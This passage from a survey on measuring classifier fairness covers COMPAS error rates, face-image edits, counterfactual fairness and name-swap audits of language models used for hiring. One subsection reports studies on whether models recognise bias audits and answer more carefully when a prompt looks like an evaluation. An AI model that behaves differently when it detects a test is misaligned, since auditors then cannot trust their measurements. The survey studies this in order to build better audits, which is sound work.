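The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in 2017 to analyse predictions of reoffending. It implies that if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positives.

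Suppose the PPV is 80% and the false negative rate 20% in both groups. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, the classifier finds 400 of the 500 positives and adds 100 false positives, so the false positive rate is 100/500, or 20%. In a second group of 1,000 with a base rate of 30%, it finds 240 of the 300 positives and adds 60 false positives, so the rate is 60/700, or 8.6%. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 20% would equalise both error rates, but the resulting 140 false positives would lower its PPV to 63%, making a positive prediction less trustworthy for that group.

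Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. Better training doesn't remove the conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending, and some American courts consult it. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which compared the scores of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They counted a medium or high score as a positive prediction.

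| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, found that among people whom the program rated as risky, about the same share of each race went on to reoffend, so a judge could read the rating the same way for everyone. Both findings are correct, but ProPublica's matters most to a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance of being wrongly rated as dangerous.

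The identity suggests that most of the gap comes from the difference in base rates. If both groups had the same PPV, as Northpointe's standard requires, and the same false negative rate, the false positive rates would still be 43% and 26%. This calculation uses a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%, roughly the figures for all defendants together.

Northpointe's defenders can make a stronger argument, because error rates can differ between groups even when every score is exactly right. Suppose each person has either a 20% or a 60% risk, and the program scores everyone correctly and flags those at 60%. Group A has 500 people at each level, and group B has 200 at 60% and 800 at 20%.

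| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

This pattern matches the one in Broward County, and it arises even when everyone's risk estimate is accurate. A gap in false positive rates is therefore not enough to show that a program exaggerates one group's risk.

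But the argument holds only if the recorded outcomes are accurate. In the COMPAS data, "reoffending" means being arrested again. If police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct, the base rate for black defendants is too high, and some of those counted as true positives would not have been arrested again had they been white. An equal PPV would then be evidence that the program had learned the bias of the police. Slicing can't detect this, because every rate in the table depends on the same labels.

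### Separate thresholds

One response to unequal error rates is to give each group its own threshold. The user of the What-If Tool, by Wexler and colleagues, chooses a definition of fairness and how much weight to give false positives relative to false negatives, and the tool automatically finds thresholds that satisfy that definition. In their census data, 28.6% of the men and 11.2% of the women earned at least $50,000. To predict a high income for equal shares of men and women, the tool had to raise the threshold for men and lower it for women.

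Separate thresholds look attractive for the smile classifier because raising the threshold for faces labelled not male would lower their false positive rate and raise their false negative rate, moving both towards the rates for men. If both rates matched the men's exactly, the PPV for faces labelled not male would rise from 88% to over 90%, while the PPV for men would stay at 83%. Equalising the error rates would therefore widen the gap in PPV, though that hardly matters for a camera.

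In the imaginary groups A and B, the program could bring group A's false positive rate down to 11% by flagging only a third of its members at 60% risk, while still flagging everyone at that risk in group B. This would spare 133 people in group A a false alarm, but it would miss another 200 who will reoffend. It would also treat people with identical risks differently because of their group, which many people regard as discrimination in itself. Supporters of equal error rates reply that a single threshold makes innocent members of group A three times as likely to suffer a false alarm, only because their group contains more people at high risk.

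Separate thresholds also require the user to know each person's group when making the decision. In a police search, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 for black people alone would cut their false positive rate from 5.5% to 0.6%, but raise their miss rate from 0.8% to 3.2%. An officer would first have to guess the ethnicity of an unknown person, perhaps from a blurred picture. Raising the threshold for everyone avoids the guess and reduces false positives from 2.7% to 0.2% overall, but increases misses from 1.0% to 2.6%.

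Police may be unwilling to reduce bias if it means fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

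## Can edits show why a classifier errs more often on one group?

Buolamwini and Gebru left open whether skin colour caused the high error rates on their photographs of darker-skinned women. Hairstyle, makeup or face shape could also be responsible. An edit that changes only one of these features can separate its effect from the others', which a comparison of error rates can't do.

### Lightening and darkening real faces

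In *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar collected 1,204 photographs of members of the same six parliaments and tested DEX, an open-source network whose score runs from 0 (female) to 1 (male). DEX misclassified 22.0% of the darker-skinned women, 3.3% of the lighter-skinned women and 0.5% of the men in each skin group.

To edit the photographs, Muthukumar separated the brightness of each pixel from its hue. Light and dark skin in these pictures differed almost entirely in brightness, so changing brightness alone could change the apparent skin type. One method shifted the brightness by a fixed amount. The other, which gave more natural results, matched the distribution of skin brightness to that of another person in the dataset. Muthukumar made many edited versions of each woman's photograph and compared their average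 score with the original's.

Lightening the darker-skinned women's skin changed most scores little. The average score stayed within 0.1 of the original for 81% of the women with the fixed shift and 70% with the matching method. The mean change was towards "female", with 95% confidence intervals of 0.0005 to 0.031 for the shift and 0.007 to 0.051 for the matching. Darkening the lighter-skinned women's skin had no significant average effect. Muthukumar concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect on the classifier's decisions.

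The effect seems somewhat larger in the error counts than in the average score. DEX misclassified 39 of the 177 darker-skinned women, and lightening corrected 8 of those errors with one method and 10 with the other. If lightening caused no new errors, it reduced the error rate from 22.0% to about 17%, which is still five times the rate for lighter-skinned women. So skin brightness may account for a fifth to a quarter of these errors, and the rest must have other causes. The average score understates the effect because DEX gave most faces a score close to 0 or 1, where even a real effect changes the probability very little.

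Some of the edited faces looked unnatural, and the program could not distinguish skin from the light falling on it. Muthukumar remarks that the ideal experiment would have people tan. The test also left out faces that the software failed to find, which were 16.5% of the darker-skinned women and 8.4% of the lighter-skinned ones, so edits to the remaining pictures cannot explain why the software missed more darker-skinned women.

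### Synthetic faces with matched hair

If skin colour is not the main cause, hair length is a likely one. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues noticed in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* that almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the parliament photographs had short hair. A classifier that treats short hair as a sign of a man would therefore make more mistakes on darker-skinned women, even if it ignored skin colour.

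They tested this with generated faces, which they edited by moving along directions in the space of codes, much as Denton and colleagues did for makeup. Each set contained eight versions of a face, covering every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two sexes. They made 1,000 sets and removed unsuitable pictures, including those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images. Because the edits did not always work as intended, human annotators rated each face for sex, skin colour, hair length, age, makeup, facial hair and expression. They used the sex that annotators perceived, rather than the intended one, as the correct answer.

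Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced dataset. On real parliament photographs, both did much worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial classifiers had. On the synthetic faces, both still made more errors on women than on men, and more on women with short hair than those with longer hair, but changing skin tone made no consistent difference. In a statistical model that predicted errors from all the rated attributes together, beards had the largest effect of the 17 categories and skin colour the smallest.

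The two kinds of test therefore suggest different additions to the training data. Tests on real photographs suggest adding darker-skinned women, while tests on synthetic ones suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin colour, and more people at the youngest and oldest ages.

The second recommendation warrants caution. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard as well, which may be why long hair did not seem to cause errors on men. Turning a darker-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which could have helped the classifiers on darker-skinned women. The generator also tended to produce Caucasian faces, so some of its darker-skinned women may have lacked other features common among real ones. All four researchers had positions at Amazon Web Services, which sells face-analysis software.

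Muthukumar's edits and these synthetic faces have different flaws, but both suggest that skin tone has a small effect, which makes that result more credible. Neither study tested the products in Gender Shades, so those products' errors could have a different cause. Whatever the cause, the gap in error rates remains, and a darker-skinned woman whom the software labels as a man is no better off if it was reacting to her hair rather than her skin.

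### Labels from commercial image services

Commercial services are harder to study because their owners can change them at any time, but a tester can still submit edited pictures. In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) tested services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai that list what a photograph shows. They collected 64,500 images from web searches for people in 129 occupations, then used a network to make the central face in each picture more masculine or more feminine in seven steps. To avoid the unwanted changes to hair seen in the makeup test, their program kept only the changes to facial skin and restored everything else from the original.

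For each label, Joo and Kärkkäinen counted how many pictures received it at each step and divided by the count for the neutral face. They measured sensitivity as the slope of a straight line through these ratios. The slope for IBM's "scientist" label was 0.254. If 100 of the neutral pictures received that label, about 75 would receive it when the faces were one unit more feminine and about 125 when they were one unit more masculine.

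| Label | Service | Slope towards masculine faces |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Clarifai | −0.273 |
| Nurse | Google | −0.073 |
| Nurse | Amazon | −0.031 |
| Engineer | Google | +0.038 |
| Surgeon | Clarifai | +0.087 |
| Scientist | IBM | +0.254 |
| Film director | Clarifai | +0.342 |

The pattern follows the real balance of men and women in many of these jobs. Joo and Kärkkäinen report that a similar edit for race had less effect overall, and not always in the expected direction. Clarifai applied "beautiful" and "physician" more often to faces edited to look white, while IBM applied "scientist" more often to faces edited to look black.

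These slopes measure how often a label appears, not how often it is wrong. But the edit doesn't change the person's job, so if a photograph shows a scientist and the label disappears when her face is made more feminine, the edit has caused a false negative. A service with a steep slope for "scientist" should therefore miss female scientists more often than male ones. A tester could check this by comparing the miss rates for women and men in real photographs of scientists.

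### When the two tests disagree

That inference from a slope to an error gap is not always safe, because a classifier can ignore group membership and still have very unequal error rates. Suppose half the people in each of two groups would repay a loan, and a classifier accepts everyone with a good credit reference and rejects everyone else. The reference correctly predicts repayment for 95% of group A but only 80% of group B, whose members have shorter credit histories, so the classifier is wrong about 5% of group A and 20% of group B. A tester who switches the group recorded on every application will see no change in the classifier's decisions, because it doesn't use that entry.

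The gap here comes from a noisier feature, and a different edit can reveal this kind of cause. For instance, if group B's photographs are blurred, a tester can blur group A's to the same degree and see whether group A's error rate rises to match group B's.

In the opposite case, a classifier uses group membership to make its error rates equal. Suppose an entrance exam understates the ability of everyone in group B by 10 points. Each group has 100 applicants. In group A, 50 score 65 and 50 score 55, and in group B, 50 score 55 and 50 score 45. In both groups, 45 of the higher scorers and 5 of the lower scorers could complete the course. The classifier adds 10 points to group B's scores and accepts anyone with at least 60. It then accepts the 50 higher scorers in each group, and its false positive and false negative rates are 10% in both.

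Switching the recorded group changes every applicant's adjusted score by 10 points. The lower scorers in group A would now get in, and the higher scorers in group B would not.

| | Ignores group (loans) | Adjusts for group (exam) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group A | 5% | 10% |
| Error rate, group B | 20% | 10% |
| Predictions that flip when the recorded group changes | 0% | 50% |

Removing the adjustment would make the exam classifier pass the swap test, but the classifier would then reject everyone in group B, including all 50 who could complete the course. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) gives a similar example about software engineers, in which a classifier can equalise its error rates between the sexes only by using sex as an input. The separate thresholds discussed earlier work the same way. A failed swap test therefore shows that the classifier uses the group label, but whether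 that use harms or protects the group depends on what the other features leave out.

### Changing the group and everything it affects

Counterfactual fairness, unlike a swap test, also changes whatever else in the record depends on the person's group. To work out what those changes would be, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, use a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which. Their example is a car insurer that predicts accidents from the colour of the car:

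race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

In a hypothetical world, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars overcharges that group, even if it doesn't record race. The car's colour is a proxy for race, so changing only the recorded race cannot reveal the overcharging.

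The formal definition covers such cases. Let A be the person's group, X their other recorded features and U the background factors that nobody recorded, such as aggressiveness. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

P(Ŷ under A = a, given X = x and A = a) = P(Ŷ under A = a′, given X = x and A = a)

where a is the person's actual group and a′ any other. "Under A = a′" means setting the group to a′ and recalculating everything that the group influences.

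The tester first infers the background factors from the actual record, then changes the group and works out what the rest of the record would have been. Suppose a driver's preference for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for the race that likes red cars and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 must have U = 2. With A = 0 and the same aggressiveness, X would have been 2. The table compares two ways of setting this driver's premium.

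| Premium | Actual | Only recorded race changed | Race and its effects changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (colour preference alone) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| X − A (adjusted for race) | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The premium based on colour alone passes the simple swap but is unfair by the causal definition, because the driver would have paid less as a member of another race. The adjusted premium fails the swap but satisfies the causal definition. An ordinary linear regression of accidents on colour and race would also produce the adjusted premium in this example, so here leaving race out of the data creates the unfairness.

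In the exam example, the adjustment is counterfactually fair for the same reason, provided that group membership affects the exam score and not ability. The loan classifier fails the causal test because some people in group B would have had a more accurate reference as members of group A. The test agrees with the error rates in these two cases, but the two can disagree. Suppose prejudiced employers make it harder for one group to find work, and some of its members default as a result. A classifier that correctly predicts who will default makes no errors in either group, but it is counterfactually unfair because some of the people who defaulted would have repaid if they had belonged to the other group.

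Kusner and colleagues applied their method to records of 21,790 American law students. They assumed that a student's earlier grades, entrance exam score and first-year grades all depend on race, sex and a hidden quantity, "knowledge", which race and sex do not affect. They then simulated the same students with a different race. Predictions of first-year grades changed even when the model was not given race, though less than when it was. Changing sex had hardly any effect. A prediction based only on the estimated knowledge was counterfactually fair, but its typical error was 0.929, compared with 0.873 for the model that used everything.

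That verdict depends on the causal graph. Someone who believes that unequal schooling gives students of different races unequal knowledge would draw an arrow from race to knowledge, and under that graph the prediction would not count as fair. Data cannot settle all such disagreements. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even when experiments are possible, and advise treating any causal model as provisional.

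### Can anyone change only race or sex?

A more basic objection is that no correct graph of this kind exists. American courts use a but-for test to determine whether the outcome would have been the same without the supposed cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Critics deny that race or sex is a single thing that can be changed in this way.

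Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the argument using graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. There was no such gap within departments. The overall gap arose because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into. In the usual causal diagram, one arrow runs from sex to admission and another from sex to choice of department. To measure direct discrimination, analysts imagine changing an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed.

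This assumes that one can change either arrow without affecting the other, a property called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, not a separate effect of sex. They compare separating the two to asking what effect being Catholic has apart from Mass, the Pope and belief in the Resurrection. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but a religion without any of these would not be Catholicism. Likewise, they argue, the "sex" left after an analyst removes all its social consequences is only a bodily trait, which is not what makes sex discrimination wrong.

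Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that a causal test cannot identify discrimination by itself, because the word "discrimination" both describes an act and condemns it. Identifying discrimination also requires an account of what the racial categories consist of and a moral theory of how people in them should be treated.

Denton and colleagues had a related worry and refused to edit CelebA's "male" attribute, especially because celebrities display a narrow range of masculinity and femininity. They recommend editing only visible features. A beard, for example, is correlated with gender, but not all men have one and having one doesn't make someone a man. Joo and Kärkkäinen did edit gender, and trained their edit on the same CelebA labels. Their slopes therefore describe how the services respond to whatever distinguishes the faces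 labelled male and female in that dataset.

One defence of such tests is that they only need to change a signal of race or sex, not the trait itself. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that sending employers identical CVs under different names leaves the applicant's race unchanged. The result is informative because names normally indicate race. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter can tell buyers that an original is a forgery and see what they offer.

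Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society in which commoners must step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. In her view, an anthropologist who studied the effect of the capes would miss the point, which is the Royals' status. Weinberger agrees that dressing a commoner in a cape would not explain why that status exists, but it would still be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently on the pavement.

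The reply works only if the signal changes beliefs about race and nothing else. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) doubt that this is possible. Studies have found that names typical of black Americans also prompt assumptions about poverty and criminal records. A researcher could treat these assumptions as part of perceiving someone's race and let them vary, or as a distortion and remove them by stating each applicant's income and criminal record. The two designs may give different answers, and choosing between them requires a view about what fair treatment is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend that choice, rather than give up experiments on discrimination.

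Weinberger's approach seems right for classifiers, within limits, because a classifier receives only pixels or columns in a table, and a tester can change those and measure the response. But the critics are right that it matters how the tester describes the edit. Muthukumar changed the brightness of skin, and the small effect shows that DEX depended little on brightness. It does not show that DEX was free of racial bias, because race as people perceive it also involves hair and facial features. Muthukumar suggests that broader ethnic differences may explain the gap. A tester who reports that "race had little effect" therefore takes a side in the dispute, and can avoid doing so by reporting that "lightening the skin corrected 8 of 39 errors".

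### How far refused people have to move

Another way to compare groups leaves everyone's race and sex unchanged. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes a method of this kind for race. In a simpler version, the tester finds the smallest change that would flip the prediction for each refused applicant, then compares the sizes of those changes between groups.

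Suppose a lender requires an income of £45,000 and refuses five people in each group. Those in group A earn between £40,000 and £44,000 and need £3,000 more on average. Those in group B earn between £25,000 and £35,000 and need £15,000 more on average. The number of errors could also be the same in both groups, so a table of error rates would show no difference. But someone refused in group A may qualify after their next pay rise, while someone refused in group B may never qualify.

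Researchers call the average distance a group's burden. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses two further standards. "Equal effectiveness" requires that the available changes help a similar share of each group. In the example, a rise of £5,000 would get everyone in group A accepted and nobody in group B. "Equal choice of recourse" requires that each group have a similar number of changes that work. If group A can succeed by earning more, paying off a debt or finding a guarantor, and group B only by earning more, the groups are unequal even when the smallest change that works is the same size for both. The paper cites research in which small alterations to the data led to required changes up to 20 times as large for marginalised groups.

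A classifier can impose an unequal burden without responding to group membership. In the example, the lender applies one rule to everyone, and the difference comes from incomes. The comparison also depends on the choice of distance measure. If distance is measured in pounds, a £5,000 rise counts as equally hard for everyone, although it is a larger proportional increase for someone on £25,000 than for someone on £44,000.

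The average income increase that refused members need can fall when a lender treats their group worse. Suppose the lender raises the required income to £50,000 for group B alone and therefore refuses five more members, who each earn £48,000. The five it already refused now need an average increase of £20,000, up from £15,000, but the new five need only £2,000 each, so the group's burden drops from £15,000 to £11,000. Averaging over all members of the group, with accepted members counted as zero, avoids this problem. If group B has 20 members, that average rises from £3,750 to £5,500.

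## Do these tests work on language models that make decisions?

An employer can turn a general-purpose language model into a classifier by writing a prompt with a job description and an applicant's CV, and asking for a yes-or-no answer on whether to interview the applicant. Similar prompts can classify loan applications or online comments. Nobody has to train the model on past decisions, and a tester can edit the CV just as they would edit a row in a table.

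The model also produces a score. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If "yes" has a probability of 0.57 and "no" has 0.38, the score is 0.57/(0.57 + 0.38) = 0.60. A setting called temperature controls how the program picks a token. At temperature 0 it picks the most probable one, so the threshold is 0.5. At temperature 1 it draws at random using these probabilities, so this applicant would get an interview in about 60% of runs. If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the tester can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

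The prompt is part of the classifier, since different wording can move the decision boundary. An audit's result may therefore not hold for the same model with another prompt.

### Swapping the names on matched CVs

Audits of these models usually copy a field experiment that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They sent employers fictitious CVs, and the CVs with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically black names.

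Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated this with 14 language models in place of the employers. For each of about 6,000 real American job advertisements, they invented four candidates, each with a school, a degree, grades and previous jobs. Each candidate had two versions, identical except for a distinctively black or white name. They prompted the models to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no", at temperature 0. This gave 24,024 pairs per model.

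Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, output yes for only the white name in 953 pairs and for only the black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. Because each advertisement appears in four pairs, Gao and colleagues calculated the margin of error by resampling whole advertisements, and the gap remained clearly above zero.

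Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. Similarly, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train models to behave well, but they did not test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from before 2024.

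Among the later models, a small Llama model had the largest racial gap, at 3.0 points. It gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total), but most of these flips cancelled each other out. A control edit, such as swapping one white name for another, would show how many flips to expect from any change of name.

### Noise from repeated runs, wording and order

A language model can give different answers to identical inputs, even at temperature 0, so a tester needs to know how much the scores vary when the input stays the same. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, describe a mistake they made in measuring this. They gave each profile six names, covering three racial groups and two sexes, and divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the typical difference between two runs with the same name. The ratio was about 2.4, which they at first took as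 a sign of substantial bias.

But the range of six random numbers is, on average, wider than the difference between two. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the name has no effect, the range across six names will still average 2.25 times the difference between two repeated runs. Comparing the six names with six repeated runs corrects for this. That comparison showed only a small effect in hiring, where white male names received the lowest scores. The effect was 0.16 to 0.31 of the standard deviation between repeated runs.

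Small changes to a prompt matter too. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that adding "Please answer this question" can make a model less accurate. The order in which a prompt lists candidates can also affect the result. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that, in rankings of four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. The largest effect of race in the same rankings was about half that size, though the data could not show that the two effects differed in size.

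Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording the instructions changed black applicants' ratings relative to white applicants' by 0.01 points on applications shared by both groups. They nearly misread this result because the ratings seemed to show a relative fall of 0.32 points when they included applications that the two groups did not share.

An audit can also go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found a persistent bias in how models judged startup pitches, based on 248,400 requests over thirteen months. During that time, the providers retired two of the models, removed another, and changed a fourth under the same name. An audit report should therefore record the date and the exact model that answered.

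### Realistic details can bring a bias back

Earlier studies found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias from simple hiring prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025) confirmed this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real CVs from information technology and four versions of the instruction. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

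Adding the details from Meta's page widened Mistral Small's gap from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. All the prompts still contained an instruction not to discriminate. Every clear gap favoured black candidates over white ones or women over men.

The gap remained about as large when Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about wanting people "from all backgrounds" from Meta's description, which might otherwise have explained the gap's direction. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks found no reliable way to predict which combination of details would produce a gap.

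These CVs came from one occupation, and the prompts mostly lacked detailed job descriptions, so the sizes of the gaps may differ in real recruitment. But the experiment shows that a model can pass a name-swap audit with one prompt and fail it with another, so an employer needs to run the audit with the full prompt it intends to use.

### Results in both directions

Models that favour women for interviews may still estimate lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate each candidate's salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini in the ordinary recruiter role, the difference was $899.

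Those versions differed in descriptive words as well as sex. The male CVs used words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women. On 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns separately from these words. The male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one for the senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The descriptive words raised the estimate in all eight cases.

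*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) suggests that many conflicts between audits stem from how the question is asked. One earlier audit found that GPT-3.5 and a Llama model preferred women when choosing between candidates but gave them lower salaries when judging candidates one at a time. Lukk asked 14 models to assess requests for charitable aid. The models rated requests from ethnic minorities slightly higher when shown each request alone, but ranked some minority groups lower when shown several requests together.

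Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models newer than those Karvonen and Marks tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correcting for multiple tests. In hiring decisions, the gap between black and white applicants was 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

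To check that their method could find a bias, they planted differences in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted difference of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish differences of 0.10 or less from zero. The result is good evidence against large gaps under these conditions. But the test used deliberately minimal prompts and only 12 basic profiles for each kind of decision, so it remains unclear whether a company's culture page would bring a gap back in these newer models, as it did in the older ones.

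### What a name signals besides race

A name can also suggest someone's social class, education, income and citizenship. Morla and colleagues prompted models to infer these traits from the names in their audit. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social and economic status they inferred also varied with race. A gap in results between two sets of names therefore reflects everything the names suggest. Critics raised the same difficulty when they questioned whether anyone can edit race alone.

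A language model's inference from a name does not always affect its decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a surname to an elite university. An auditor who finds this association still has to test whether the surname changes who gets the job.

Removing names from CVs doesn't remove every clue to ethnicity. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that nine models could recover ethnicity from other details in anonymised CVs, with perfect accuracy when the clues were prominent. Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by adding membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which have mostly black students, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

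The colleges differ in more than racial makeup, so Karvonen and Marks also altered the models internally. Using separate examples, they found the direction in which a model's internal activity differed between black and white people, and did the same for sex. They then set the activity for every input to the midpoint along those directions. This usually reduced the gaps, including those caused by the colleges, to less than one percentage point. So the college effect probably depended on the model's internal representation of race, which editing the CV alone could not have shown.

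### Do models recognise an audit?

A model that recognises a bias test might answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several aid requests. In transparent prompts, the requests differed only in the person's name, while in disguised prompts they also described different situations. The racial gap was $36 in the transparent prompts and $121 in the disguised ones.

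Lukk considers this consistent with models recognising the test, but equal shares are also the obvious answer to identical requests. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by including candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models ranked these candidates equal every time, as they did when only race differed.

Vohra and Ravikiran also showed each model its earlier prompt and asked what the request was for. The models described the transparent prompts as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time, whether the candidates differed in race or in a hobby. They did so for the disguised prompts 2% of the time. That rate rose to 70% when the question listed possible purposes, but the list itself probably suggested the answer, because the rate was 74% for similar prompts with no racial difference.

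Models can clearly identify a transparent audit when asked about it afterwards. It is less certain that they notice during the test and change their decisions as a result. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) provides some more direct evidence. It varied how obvious a test of gender bias was, and Lukk cites it for the finding that models gave more socially desirable answers when the prompt looked like an evaluation. Disguised prompts are the safer choice even without proof that recognition affects hiring decisions, because identical applications give a model little reason to prefer anyone.

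### Can a model flip its own answer?

A user can ask a language model for a counterfactual explanation directly. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each model answered a question, tried to edit the input so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the edited version. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The last column gives the average size of the successful edits in new conversations, as a percentage of the text's length.

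| Task | Reached target in a new conversation | Reached target with earlier conversation visible | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no decisions about people | 90% | 77% | 30% |
| Predicting income from census data | 67% | 99% | 9% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 88% | 71% | 48% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94% | 86% | 42% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 87% | 69% | 38% |
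| School mathematics | 13% | 61% | 5% |

The middle columns should agree because both use the same edited input. In the income task, the model nearly always gave the target answer when the conversation included its attempt to produce that answer. A third of those edits failed to produce it in a new conversation. Anyone checking a self-generated counterfactual should therefore use a new conversation.

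A model can easily change the answer if its edit can be any size. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the smallest edit that changes the answer. They used three datasets about income, house prices and heart disease. Each contained every possible combination of values for two to four features, between 1,600 and 1,936 combinations. They asked seven models to classify every combination, which revealed exactly where each model's decision boundary lay.

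When o3 was asked only for a counterfactual, its edits changed its answer every time. But they overshot the nearest input that would have changed the answer by 16% to 50% of the greatest possible distance in the dataset. To make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and five bedrooms, in 46% of cases. This is like telling the refused loan applicant that they would have succeeded with an income of £200,000, when £45,000 was enough.

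When asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 15% of the edits were the smallest that would work. An applicant who followed such advice would often be refused again.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failed edits. Of one model's failed edits, 91% also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so the boundary was not shifting at random. o3 always identified the nearest of four records, so arithmetic was not the problem either. They also read 30 samples of another model's written reasoning and found that the model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

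Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own answer changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Asking a model to identify the important words before editing made the edits smaller and closer to the words that people had marked as relevant, but less likely to change the answer. An edit that looks sensible to a reader can therefore be a worse guide to the model's behavior.

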